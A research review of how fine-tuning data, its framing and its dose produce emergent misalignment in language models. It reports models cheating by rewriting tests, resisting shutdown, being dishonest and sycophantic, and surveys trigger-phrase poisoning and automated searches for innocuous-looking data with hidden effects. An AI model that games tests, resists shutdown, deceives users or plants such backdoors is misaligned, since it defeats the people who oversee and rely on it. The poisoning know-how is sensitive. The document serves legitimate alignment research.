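Wang and colleagues attribute broad misalignment to a persona. They found a feature in GPT-4o that is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Training on correct advice in the same subjects as the bad advice caused no broad misalignment. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned from bad advice as the normal version did, although it had little safety training to lose.

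Drake and Eberstadt tested both accounts on the same models, with secure code as the matched harmless arm. They measured each model's shift as a cosine, which is 1 for a shift exactly along a direction and −1 for one exactly against it. These are the results for copies of the assistant Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

| Training | Shift along alignment direction | Shift along persona direction | Misaligned answers |
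|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, adapter | about −0.75 to −0.80 | +0.11 | 3.4% |
| Secure code, adapter | about −0.75 to −0.80 | about 0 | about 0.1% |
| Insecure code, all weights | about −0.75 to −0.80 | −0.10 | 0.3% |

All three moved back towards the base model by a similar amount, but only the one that also moved towards the persona became noticeably misaligned. Adapter training on insecure code also raised misalignment by 1.4 points over secure code in the base model, which has no assistant training to lose. This is good evidence that the erosion of assistant training was not enough on its own to cause the misalignment. It also means that Giordani's drift could have occurred without any harmful data.

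The persona evidence also has weaknesses. Drake and Eberstadt derived the persona direction from adapter models trained on insecure code, so those models' top scores on it are less surprising. When they steered a model away from the persona during training on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking a set of persona directions throughout training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero. But the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice it was trained on, so it may have stayed safe because it learned so little.

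*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* rejects the idea of a general evil persona. It found that misbehaviour increased with closeness to the training data only after fine-tuning. Across four models, the correlation between distance from the training data and misbehaviour averaged −0.75 after training on insecure code, but only −0.08 when the researchers told the original models to be evil. The researchers also took the misalignment direction from an insecure-code model and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, when it should have fallen if both datasets had brought out the same character.

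Matched harmless arms suggest that the amount of erosion depends on the model. These are Costa and Vicente's average alignment scores, where 100 is fully aligned:

| Model | Before | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The GPT models showed no drop after fine-tuning on secure code, so general drift does not explain their misalignment. In Qwen3, fine-tuning on secure code produced about a third of the drop seen with insecure code. However, the secure and insecure datasets contain different answers, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of framing.

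The educational-insecure arm would be a better match because its answers are identical to those in the insecure arm, but Drake and Eberstadt did not include it when they compared the two directions. If the educational and insecure models moved equally far towards the base model but only the insecure models moved towards the persona, the stated purpose would have changed the character the model learned without changing the erosion.

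## How many framed examples are enough

The size of a real framing effect, one that doesn't come from damage or drift, depends on how much framed text the model trained on. This dose can mean the number of distinct framed texts, the number of framed tokens, the framed share of the training set, or the number of passes over the data. Changing one of these usually changes another, so a claim such as "500 examples are enough" is incomplete.

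Suppose a training set has 400 framed and 1,600 neutral texts of 100 tokens each, and a model makes one pass over them in batches of 20. It processes 40,000 framed tokens. Every change in this table doubles that to 80,000:

| Change | Distinct framed texts | Neutral texts | Framed share of texts | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1,600 | 20% | 100 |
| Replace 400 neutral texts with new framed ones | 800 | 1,200 | 40% | 100 |
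| Replace 400 neutral texts with copies of the framed ones | 400 | 1,200 | 40% | 100 |
| Add 400 new framed texts | 800 | 1,600 | 33% | 120 |
| Double the whole set with new texts | 800 | 3,200 | 20% | 200 |
| Make a second pass over the same set | 400 | 1,600 | 20% | 200 |
| Make the framed texts twice as long | 400 | 1,600 | 20% (33% of tokens) | 100 |

If one of these changes strengthens the effect, the researcher can't tell which quantity was responsible. It is more useful to compare replacing neutral texts with new framed ones and replacing them with copies of existing framed ones, because the two changes differ only in the number of distinct framed texts. Keeping the number of training steps constant is not enough by itself, because adding data then reduces the number of passes over each example. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms, trained each type of model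 for a fixed number of steps, so every doubling of the data halved the number of passes. The paper acknowledges that its curves can't separate the effect of more data from that of less training on each example.

### New texts or more passes

Betley and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000 or all 6,000 distinct examples of insecure code, repeating the smaller sets so that training lasted equally long. Models trained on 500 distinct examples almost never gave misaligned answers to the main test questions, although they had processed about as much insecure code as the others. Broad misalignment therefore seems to require variety in the data as well as quantity.

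For other outcomes, the evidence on repetition is mixed. O'Neill and colleagues found that training on 10,000 fresh examples instead of repeating 5,000 lowered the loss on new text, but further passes over the same examples did not. Their models began to overfit after two passes. In a different setup, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that models tolerated 64 repetitions before overfitting. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept the number of updates fixed and got better scores on hard reasoning problems with fewer examples and more passes. Repetition can also spread misbehaviour if the dataset is large enough. In Hu and colleagues' metaphor experiments, misalignment on security questions rose from 2.27% after one pass over the medical data to 47.1% after 20.

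### Building a series of doses

Every item in a set of minimal pairs has a framed and a neutral version, so a researcher can reduce the number of framed examples by switching some items to their neutral version. This keeps the topics and the number of training steps the same, whereas removing framed examples also reduces the total amount of training. In the earlier invented example, removing every framed document would lower the misbehaviour rate from 12% to the untrained model's 5%, but 3 of those 7 points would come from training on less text about the topic. Replacing every framed document with its neutral version would lower the rate only to the neutral arm's 8%, and this 4-point drop is the framing effect.

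The sets should also be nested, so that the 100 framed items at one dose are among the 400 at the next. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause. If the researcher draws each set separately, the set of 100 may contain several powerful examples that the set of 400 lacks, and the larger dose could look weaker. Even with nested sets, the result depends on which items come first, so each seed should use its own random order.

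The drawback of replacing neutral texts with framed ones is that the number of framed texts and their share of the set rise together. Separating their effects requires another series with the same number of framed texts and more neutral ones.

### A worked curve

Suppose that n distinct framed texts, within a training set of fixed size, raise a behaviour by

$$E(n) = \frac{20n}{n+400}$$

percentage points. Then 100 texts raise it by 4 points, 400 by 10 and 1,600 by 16. The effect approaches 20 points but never reaches it. Solving for n gives the number of texts needed for an effect of a given size:

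$$n = \frac{400E}{20-E}.$$

A 5-point effect takes 133 texts and a 10-point effect takes 400. Nothing special happens to the model at either number, so a threshold is meaningful only if the researcher states the effect size it refers to.

The smallest number of framed texts that produces a detectable effect depends on how many models the researcher trains. With seven seeds per arm, as in the earlier examples, a researcher can reliably detect a 4-point effect, which takes 100 texts to produce. With 28 seeds per arm, a researcher can detect a 2-point effect, which takes only 44 texts. The apparent minimum falls by more than half, although the models respond to the texts in the same way.

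A threshold also needs a margin of error, which is much wider where the curve flattens. If the estimated effect could be off by 1 point in either direction, the threshold for 5 points lies between 100 and 171 texts, and the threshold for 16 points lies between 1,200 and 2,267.

The framing effect might also shrink at high doses, if framing changes how quickly models learn a behaviour but not how much of it they eventually learn. Suppose that n framed texts still raise the behaviour by 20n/(n+400) points, and that n neutral texts with the same content raise it by 20n/(n+800). The difference between the arms is 1.8 points with 100 texts, peaks at 3.4 points with about 570, and falls to 1.3 points with 5,000. A researcher who tested only 5,000 texts could easily miss the effect.

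The corrective data of Hu and colleagues hint at such a decline, since masking metaphors mattered less with 100 examples than with 10.

### A sharp threshold or a smooth rise

Some researchers describe a behaviour as appearing suddenly once the dose passes a certain level. To test for this, a researcher can add a steepness parameter h to the curve:

$$E(n) = \frac{20\,n^h}{n^h + 400^h}.$$

Setting h = 1 gives the worked curve. With a larger h, the effect is still 10 points at 400 texts, but it rises more steeply around that number. Raising the effect from 10% to 90% of its maximum takes 81 times as many texts when h = 1 (from 44 to 3,600), but only three times as many when h = 4 (from 231 to 693).

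In a real experiment the maximum, the midpoint and h are all unknown, so two or three doses are too few. A reasonable design would use a neutral arm and seven doses from 50 to 3,200 texts, each twice the one before. The researcher would then estimate h with an interval that allows for variation between runs. An interval from 0.8 to 1.6 would be evidence against a sharp threshold, while one from 0.8 to 6 would be inconclusive.

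The average over runs can look smooth even if every model changes abruptly, because different runs may change at different doses. So the researcher should also look at individual runs near the midpoint. If their results cluster around 0 and 20 points, with few in between, each model has probably switched from one state to another. If the results all lie near 10, the change is gradual.

Scoring can instead make a gradual change look sudden. If the typical alignment rating falls steadily from 60 to 20 as the dose rises, the share of answers below the usual cutoff of 30 stays near zero for a while and then jumps. Plotting the ratings themselves would show the steady decline.

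A steep curve is also weaker evidence than it appears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) limits the term "phase transition" to changes that become sharper as the model, data or computing power grows. Its criteria also include a separate measurement, connected to the mechanism, that changes at the same point.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers and tracked the "toxic persona" feature, which they had linked to misalignment. The feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data were incorrect. At that level the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test, and their behaviour changed only at a much higher proportion. The apparent threshold in behaviour may therefore be partly a product of the test.

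### How much bad data a model tolerates

Wang and colleagues kept these mixtures at 6,000 examples and replaced correct answers with incorrect ones. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice (1,500 examples) was bad. With code, it appeared in the same model only once 75% of the examples (4,500) were insecure, three times as many.

The type of harmless data in the mixture also matters. Dubiński and colleagues found that 10% ordinary conversation was enough to hide the effect of insecure code on the standard questions. Wang and colleagues used secure code as the harmless data and still saw misalignment when secure code made up 25% of the mixture. One likely explanation is that the conversations resemble the test questions, so they teach the model how to answer them. The two studies also used different judges, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the comparison is another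 reason to dilute framed texts with neutral versions of the same items rather than with whatever harmless text is available.

The test prompt changes the curve just as much. With the coding template, GPT-4o's misalignment rate was already 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of the fine-tuning data, close to its rate at 90%. Insecure code had almost no effect on answers to the ordinary questions at either share.

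The average also hides differences between questions. On some, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, and on others it appeared abruptly. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares to check this, and the intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

The same pattern can appear when the harmful and harmless examples closely resemble each other. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, and never to one bored on a road trip.

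Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) looked for a general limit in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, with 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers correct and three seeds for each mixture. They conclude that at least half of the data must be correct. But they describe the effects of smaller amounts of bad data inconsistently. They write in the abstract that 10% to 25% incorrect data dramatically harms performance in the subject but not moral alignment, call both effects insignificant in the results section, and report about ten times as many dangerous and misaligned answers in the discussion. In their graphs, alignment suffers noticeably only above 75% incorrect data, and not at all for code.

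Their curves also use the original GPT-4o as the point for 100% correct data, so drift alone could explain the last step of each curve. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has a better design for this purpose because it inserts bad examples into real post-training data at 10%, 25% and 50%, and also fine-tunes models on the same kind of data without bad examples.

Reversing misalignment can take much less data than causing it. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it on secure code. Misalignment almost disappeared after 35 steps of four examples, or about 140 in all, though their summary table says 200. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. However, their test prompts contained no cues from the training data. In a similar experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the model still gave some misaligned answers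 to prompts that used the coding template, even after training on 10,000 harmless conversations. A few hundred good examples may therefore be enough to change a model's ordinary answers without removing what it learned from the earlier training.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

The best evidence on whether the number of framed examples must grow in proportion to the rest of the training data comes from research on poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful texts in a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models more clean data. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase,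 but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. In another test, models needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. If so, the number of examples is only a proxy for the number of updates.

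These results may not apply to framing. Clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so they don't teach the model anything different about what follows it, whereas a framing without a trigger competes with neutral texts about the same subject. Saxena found that dilution had little effect on triggered misalignment. Models trained on 1,247 pieces of harmful medical advice with a trigger gave misaligned answers to 12.2–22.8% of questions that contained the trigger. Adding harmless advice changed the range to 11.8–21.8%, but the dilution was slight because there were only 423 harmless examples.

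Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, argue that the share matters for smaller models. They fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote to number puzzles. In about 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, o4-mini had cheated, for example by rewriting the test. The models still almost never cheated after this fine-tuning, but when reinforcement learning then rewarded them for passing the test, the cheating rate of Qwen2.5-7B rose to as much as 96%. Without the fine-tuning, the same model did not learn to cheat during reinforcement learning. A test given straight after fine-tuning would therefore have missed nearly all of the examples' effect.

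Khalifa and colleagues studied the share of cheating examples by replacing honest solutions with cheating ones in a set kept at 2,000 examples. With 5% cheating examples, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a cheating rate of about 19%, and with 10% or 20% it reached about 45% to 52%. They attribute this to the share and contrast it with the fixed number that Souly and colleagues found. But in a set of 2,000, these shares are 100, 200 and 400 cheating examples, so the number could equally explain the result. In the poisoning experiments, 100 examples were also too few. Two more arms would help separate the effect of number from that of share, one with 100 cheating examples in a set of 500 (20%) and one with 400 in a set of 8,000 (5%).

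For general damage, the share does seem to be the relevant measure. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studied how much corrupted text worsens a model's predictions on clean text. It measures the damage as

$$\Delta(\epsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1,$$

where ε is the corrupted share and P is perplexity on clean text. The damage followed an approximate power law, meaning that multiplying the share by a given factor multiplies the damage by a constant factor. The exponent drifted during training, so even this relationship has no single set of numbers.

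A framing meant to change a model's behaviour everywhere is probably closer to this case than to a trigger, but the evidence from synthetic documents is mixed. Jose and Stastny diluted their documents about reward hacking with ordinary web text to various degrees and found that this did not reduce the misalignment the documents caused before reinforcement learning. They cite earlier work in which documents linking reward hacking with misalignment did not cause misalignment when they made up only 1% of the mix.

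### Doses and effects across the experiments

The table lists experiments in rough order of dose. "Framing" means the content stayed about the same, and "mixed" means framing and content both changed or the experiment can't separate their effects.

| Study | Dose | Varied | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubiński and colleagues | 90 answers among 3,000 others | content | gives Hitler's name 31% of the time in the training format |
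| Brazilek and Dunn | 100 short passages | mixed | arms up to 0.19 apart in preference score |
| Khalifa and colleagues | about 190 of 15,599 solutions | content | up to 96% cheating after reinforcement learning |
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents | content | gibberish after a trigger |
| Wu and colleagues | 343 replies | content | trained belief chosen 14 to 24 points more often |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,500 of 6,000 answers | content | broad misalignment appears (health advice) |
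| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | 2,700 documents | content | 55.7% on an animal-welfare test, against 44.8% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3,667 replies | framing (tone) | errors up 7.4 points from the original models |
| Betley and colleagues | 6,000 answers | framing (request) | 20% misaligned, against almost none |
| Gisler and colleagues | 10,000 paraphrases | writer's hidden preference | dolphins named 19.1 points more often |
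| Jhaveri and colleagues | 15,172 documents | mixed | misbehaviour down 39.1 points from the original model |
| Hu and colleagues | 19,000 answers, 20 passes | mixed | 28.8% misaligned with metaphors masked, against 47.1% |
| Anthropic | about 30 million tokens | mixed | 3% harmful actions with fuller reasoning, against 15% |
| Li and colleagues | 41 million tokens of documents | mixed | 5% harmful actions, against 48% without the documents |
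| Hu, Wright and colleagues | 92 to 150 million tokens | content | 9.1% reward hacking, against 3.5% |
| Jose and Stastny | 200 million tokens | mixed | misalignment of 0.37 to 0.55, against 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Tice and colleagues | about 5 billion tokens | content | 9% misaligned choices, against 45% |

Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared documents about animal welfare with documents about urban density. Their result held after further training on 5,000 unrelated questions and answers.

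The researchers chose these amounts, and the effect may have needed far less. In the experiment by Hu, Wright and colleagues, most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens. Some kinds of text can also take more tokens to produce the same effect. Anthropic's three million tokens of ethical advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios closer to the test.

Only two of the experiments in the table come close to changing framing alone, and neither produced a dose curve for framing. Betley and colleagues varied the number of insecure-code examples, which gives a curve for harmful content. A curve for framing would need both the insecure and the educational arm at each dose. Li and colleagues' curves, which run from 1,250 to 80,000 demonstrations, compare models with and without the documents, so they don't isolate framing either. We therefore don't know the shape of the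 framing curve, or whether it levels off as the invented one does.

### Why the numbers do not transfer

Brazilek and Dunn suggest that 100 passages are close to the minimum for a model with 7 billion parameters, because their five largest effects on Llama-3.2-1B were all smaller on Mistral-7B. The effect of expressing certainty rather than uncertainty fell from 0.192 to 0.013, and the effect of moral vocabulary fell from 0.174 to 0.073. But the effects of harm intensity (0.103 and 0.110) and immediacy (0.069 on each) were about the same on both models. If the larger model simply needed more text, all the effects should have shrunk. The models also come from different families, and Brazilek and Dunn didn't try other numbers of passages.

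Souly and colleagues needed about the same number of poisoned documents for models of different sizes. However, models of similar size can respond very differently to the same data. Qwen2.5-7B learned to cheat during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated after the same training.

The learning rate can matter as much as the number of texts, so a count of examples alone is a poor guide to how much training a model received. Brazilek and Dunn trained on 100 passages, making 50 updates at a peak learning rate of 0.0004. Jose and Stastny mixed 56,000 framed documents with 56,000 ordinary ones, which takes about 7,000 updates in batches of 16, and used a learning rate of 0.00001. Multiplying updates by learning rate gives a rough measure of training, which is 0.02 for the first study and 0.07 for the second. By this measure, the second study used 560 times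 as many framed texts but only 3.5 times as much training. The measure ignores the length of the texts and changes in the learning rate during training.

Results also depend on the outcome measure. Domingues and colleagues scored the same fine-tuned models on the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment and on their own set of eight behaviours. The two measures had a correlation of 0.84 across all 104 combinations of model and dataset, but they ranked 21% of dataset pairs in opposite orders. A dose that is enough for one measure may therefore be too small for another. A researcher using a new model or test needs to run a new series of doses, perhaps starting with 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 framed texts in a dataset of fixed size.

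## Evidence from training data that was not built in pairs

Most training data has no matched version, and developers often notice a side effect before they know what caused it. Evidence from such data covers many more kinds of text than the paired experiments do. But the wording, topic and source usually change together, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered.

### Searching for side effects

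Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, which they had built by hand or found by accident. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search and produced 6,575. Each contains about 150 requests and answers, and training on it makes a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, acting distressed or talking as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

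About a third of the 6,575 datasets came from an evolutionary search, just over half from methods based on subliminal learning, and the rest from a small model trained to rewrite existing answers. In the evolutionary search, one language model writes short descriptions of possible datasets, and another turns each description into examples. The researchers fine-tune a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on the examples and test it. They keep the descriptions whose datasets cause the behaviour while looking harmless, and the first language model makes small edits to them for the next round. They ran the search for 40 rounds per behaviour and fine-tuned on about 190,000 datasets in all.

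A long search can select datasets that score well only because the judge makes mistakes. Ye and colleagues therefore used a cheap judge during the search and stronger models to check the results afterwards. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still raised the target behaviour above the untrained model's normal range, according to the new judge. Three further models read each dataset and tried to pick its target from the list of eight behaviours. All three failed for 20% of the datasets. One of these consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

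The rewriting method comes closest to a paired experiment. The rewriter receives real questions and answers and changes only the answers. It earns a reward when training on its version would make the target behaviour more likely, but its instructions never mention that behaviour. In an early test with a preference for academia as the target, datasets from the trained rewriter scored an average of 0.156 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for datasets from the same rewriter before training. The rewritten answers may differ in content as well as wording, so this isn't evidence about framing alone. Still, the rewritten datasets were harder for the three models to identify than those from the evolutionary search.

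Some of the 6,575 side effects are probably drift, because Ye and colleagues later found that ordinary training data also passed their threshold for some behaviours. For a second collection, with 18 behaviours, they trained 40 models on random sets of 150 ordinary examples and accepted only datasets that beat the average of these models by three standard deviations. When they retrained on 540 of the accepted datasets, 66% passed again. Of those, 96% also caused at least one untargeted behaviour.

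### What readers miss

Ye and colleagues also asked machine-learning researchers to predict the side effects of 64 datasets. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions from 21 participants, who saw ten examples by default and could open the rest. Because many datasets cause several behaviours, the researchers scored the predictions in two ways:

| A prediction counts as correct if it names | Random guess | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
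|---|---|---|---|
| any behaviour the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| the behaviour the search aimed for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The scores in the first row depend heavily on one behaviour. Since 67% of the datasets made the model resist shutdown, someone who always predicted shutdown resistance would have scored higher than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol also usually predicted it when it missed the intended behaviour. The scores in the second row avoid this problem, but they count some correct predictions as wrong.

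An experimenter who reads two training sets and concludes that they differ only in framing is relying on a similar skill. Reading can show that a rewrite has added a fact or dropped a warning, but it is much weaker evidence that the two sets will teach the same things apart from the framing. The paired experiments also suggest this, since students of a model with a preference for dolphins picked up that preference from paraphrases that looked faithful.

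However, the 63% figure doesn't measure how often experimenters overlook a confound, because the search selected datasets that were hard to predict and the participants had no matched version to compare them with. A reader who sees two versions of the same item side by side may notice more. The risk of missing a confound is another reason to use several independent rewrites per arm, since an unnoticed quirk is unlikely to recur in all of them unless the rewriting instruction produces it. A language model can help look for such quirks, but larger models were not reliably better at this.

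### Forecasting misalignment from the data

*Alignment Forecasting* tests whether anyone can predict misalignment before training. Its benchmark has over 5,000 questions, each about one model, one dataset and one kind of failure, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning will increase that kind of failure. An increase counts only if statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after training on harmless questions and answers.

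The main measure is the probability that a forecaster rates a randomly chosen case with an increase higher than a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Seventeen leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. A more elaborate system reached 0.80. In it, one model inspects the dataset and writes a report, and another scores how strongly the data push towards each failure. A simple statistical model then combines these scores with how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments and how often the target model already shows it.

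Reading the data helps the system, which scored 0.74 without it. But the system mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is overall, and the benchmark has no pairs that differ only in framing. The benchmark's harmful datasets also tie each failure to one subject, with sycophancy in business advice and deliberate underperformance in coding, so a forecaster could do well on them without knowing whether the subject or the behaviour made a dataset harmful.

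The datasets that replace 10% to 50% of real training conversations with bad examples are closer to a controlled comparison. In conversations from one source, UltraChat, raising the share of sycophantic examples from 0 to 50% increased the failure rate only slightly and barely changed forecast accuracy. A related test replaced 100 of 1,000 ordinary conversations with sycophantic business advice, which changed the topic as well as adding sycophancy. Using honest answers to the same business questions as a comparison would separate the effect of the topic from that of the sycophancy.

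The researchers also used forecasts to decide which examples to delete from 1,000 UltraChat conversations, and compared this with deleting the same number at random. These are the average increases in misaligned choices after training, in percentage points:

| Model | All 1,000 kept | 244 deleted using forecasts | 244 deleted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
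| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

In GPT-4.1, deleting examples at random worked better than deleting the ones the forecasts picked out. Without the random deletions for comparison, the forecasts would seem to have found the harmful examples in all three models. In Qwen, random deletion doubled the increase, so an arbitrary change to ordinary data can shift a model by about as much as some of the smaller framing effects. Differences of this size could also come from chance in training.

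### Business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the clearest case from a commercial model. The previous model, Opus 4.7, had training focused on business skills and on resisting other AI agents that try to cheat it. Anthropic found that this training contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

In a simulation, both models ran a vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Opus 4.8 did not show the misconduct seen in Opus 4.7, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. At the highest effort setting, it finished with $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

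Ye and colleagues cite this as a case of ordinary-looking data with a surprising effect. Anthropic's account is less specific. The company refers to training environments, which suggests reinforcement learning rather than a fixed set of texts, and doesn't describe the evidence for its conclusion. Removing the training took away both the business skills and the practice against hostile agents at once, and Opus 4.8 may also have differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, suspects that the removal also made the new model more vulnerable to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in the material a model reads).

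The case is good evidence that useful training can have a harmful side effect. It can't show whether the cause was the subject, the hostile opponents, the rewards or the way the tasks described success. A model that negotiates badly may have fewer opportunities to profit from lying, so its loss of skill could explain some of the improvement in the simulation.

### Changing values in Olmo 3

Outsiders can follow the training of Olmo 3 closely because its developers released the data and a copy of the model from each stage. One 2026 study gave the 7-billion-parameter version about 44,000 requests after each stage. Each request implicitly set two values against each other, and the study ranked 265 values by how strongly the model's answers favoured them.

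The ranking changed most during two stages. Fine-tuning on example conversations, some of them about safety, moved the model towards cautious values. Preference training, which shows the model two answers and makes the preferred one relatively more probable, then moved it back towards less cautious values. The final round of reinforcement learning changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

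These shifts may largely be a single change. For many cautious values, the answer that best expressed them was a refusal, so a model that refuses more often appears to change dozens of values at once. The values still tended to move together in the study's second test, which had no refusals.

In one of the study's comparisons, the researchers trained Olmo on 16,000 preference examples and, in a separate run, on the same examples with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The swapped version changed the model's values more, mostly towards caution. Topic and source can't explain this difference, because both runs used the same requests and answers. But the swap changes which answer the model is trained to prefer, so it doesn't test framing.

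Training on a dataset meant to teach harmlessness made Olmo less safe, even though the dataset's preferred answers were safer than its rejected ones. The study's explanation is that even the preferred answers were much less safe than the ones Olmo already gave. Similarly, a framed training set can be more moral than its neutral counterpart and still make a model less moral than it was before training.

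The researchers also tried to predict the changes from the data alone. Their predictions were usually better than chance, but they call the results somewhat inconclusive and suspect that their approximations were too simple. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a similar method for preference data, which predicts which behaviours training will strengthen or weaken and traces them to particular examples. Like other per-document attribution, this can narrow the search for a cause, but testing a suspected feature still requires changing it and retraining.

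### Turning a suspected dataset into a pair

Suppose a company finds that training on its negotiation transcripts makes a model less honest. In many of the transcripts, the assistant bluffs, and a closing summary calls this "smart business". The company suspects the praise is the cause, but the cause could equally be the bluffing or the subject of negotiation.

The company should first repeat the original experiment with new seeds, comparing the suspected data with the same amount of ordinary data. It noticed this dataset because the result was unusually bad, so the first measurement probably overstates the effect.

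Next, one model rewrites every closing summary twice. One version keeps the praise in different words, and the other reports the bluff neutrally at about the same length. The rest of each transcript, including the bluff itself, stays the same. The company trains a copy of the same starting model on each version, with the rest of the training unchanged. The results might look like this:

| Data added to the training | Dishonest answers |
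|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 6% |
| Original negotiation data | 14% |
| Rewritten, praise kept | 13% |
| Rewritten, praise removed | 8% |

The praise accounts for 5 points, the difference between the two rewritten versions. The version without praise differs from the original data by 6 points, but rewriting alone seems to account for one of those. The remaining 2 points come from something else in the negotiation data. With the spread between runs assumed in the earlier examples, about five seeds per arm would be enough to detect the 5-point difference.

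If rewording the praise had also reduced the rate to 8%, the cause would more likely be some detail of the original wording. If both rewritten versions had stayed at 13%, the company could leave the summaries alone and rewrite the bluffs instead, which would test a difference in conduct rather than framing.

This pair shows whether the praise matters in negotiation data, but not whether it would have the same effect in other data. To find out, the company could add similar praise to poker commentaries that describe bluffs neutrally, and compare them with commentaries given neutral additions of the same length.

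Retraining a large commercial model this many times is rarely affordable, so the company would probably start with a small one. This approach has some support, since 72% of the datasets in Ye and colleagues' first collection also had their effect on all five other models tested, which had 1 to 14 billion parameters. The share was only 53% among datasets whose target none of the three models had identified. A null result in a small model is therefore weak evidence that the large one is safe, especially when nobody can see why the data would cause the problem.

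Their collection also makes new pairs easy to build and test, because each dataset is short and works on a small model. A researcher could choose datasets whose effects survive retraining, have a language model suggest several features that might be responsible, and rewrite one feature at a time. If none of these rewrites reduces the effect but changing all the features together does, the cause is probably a combination of features, which no pair that changes only one feature would have revealed.
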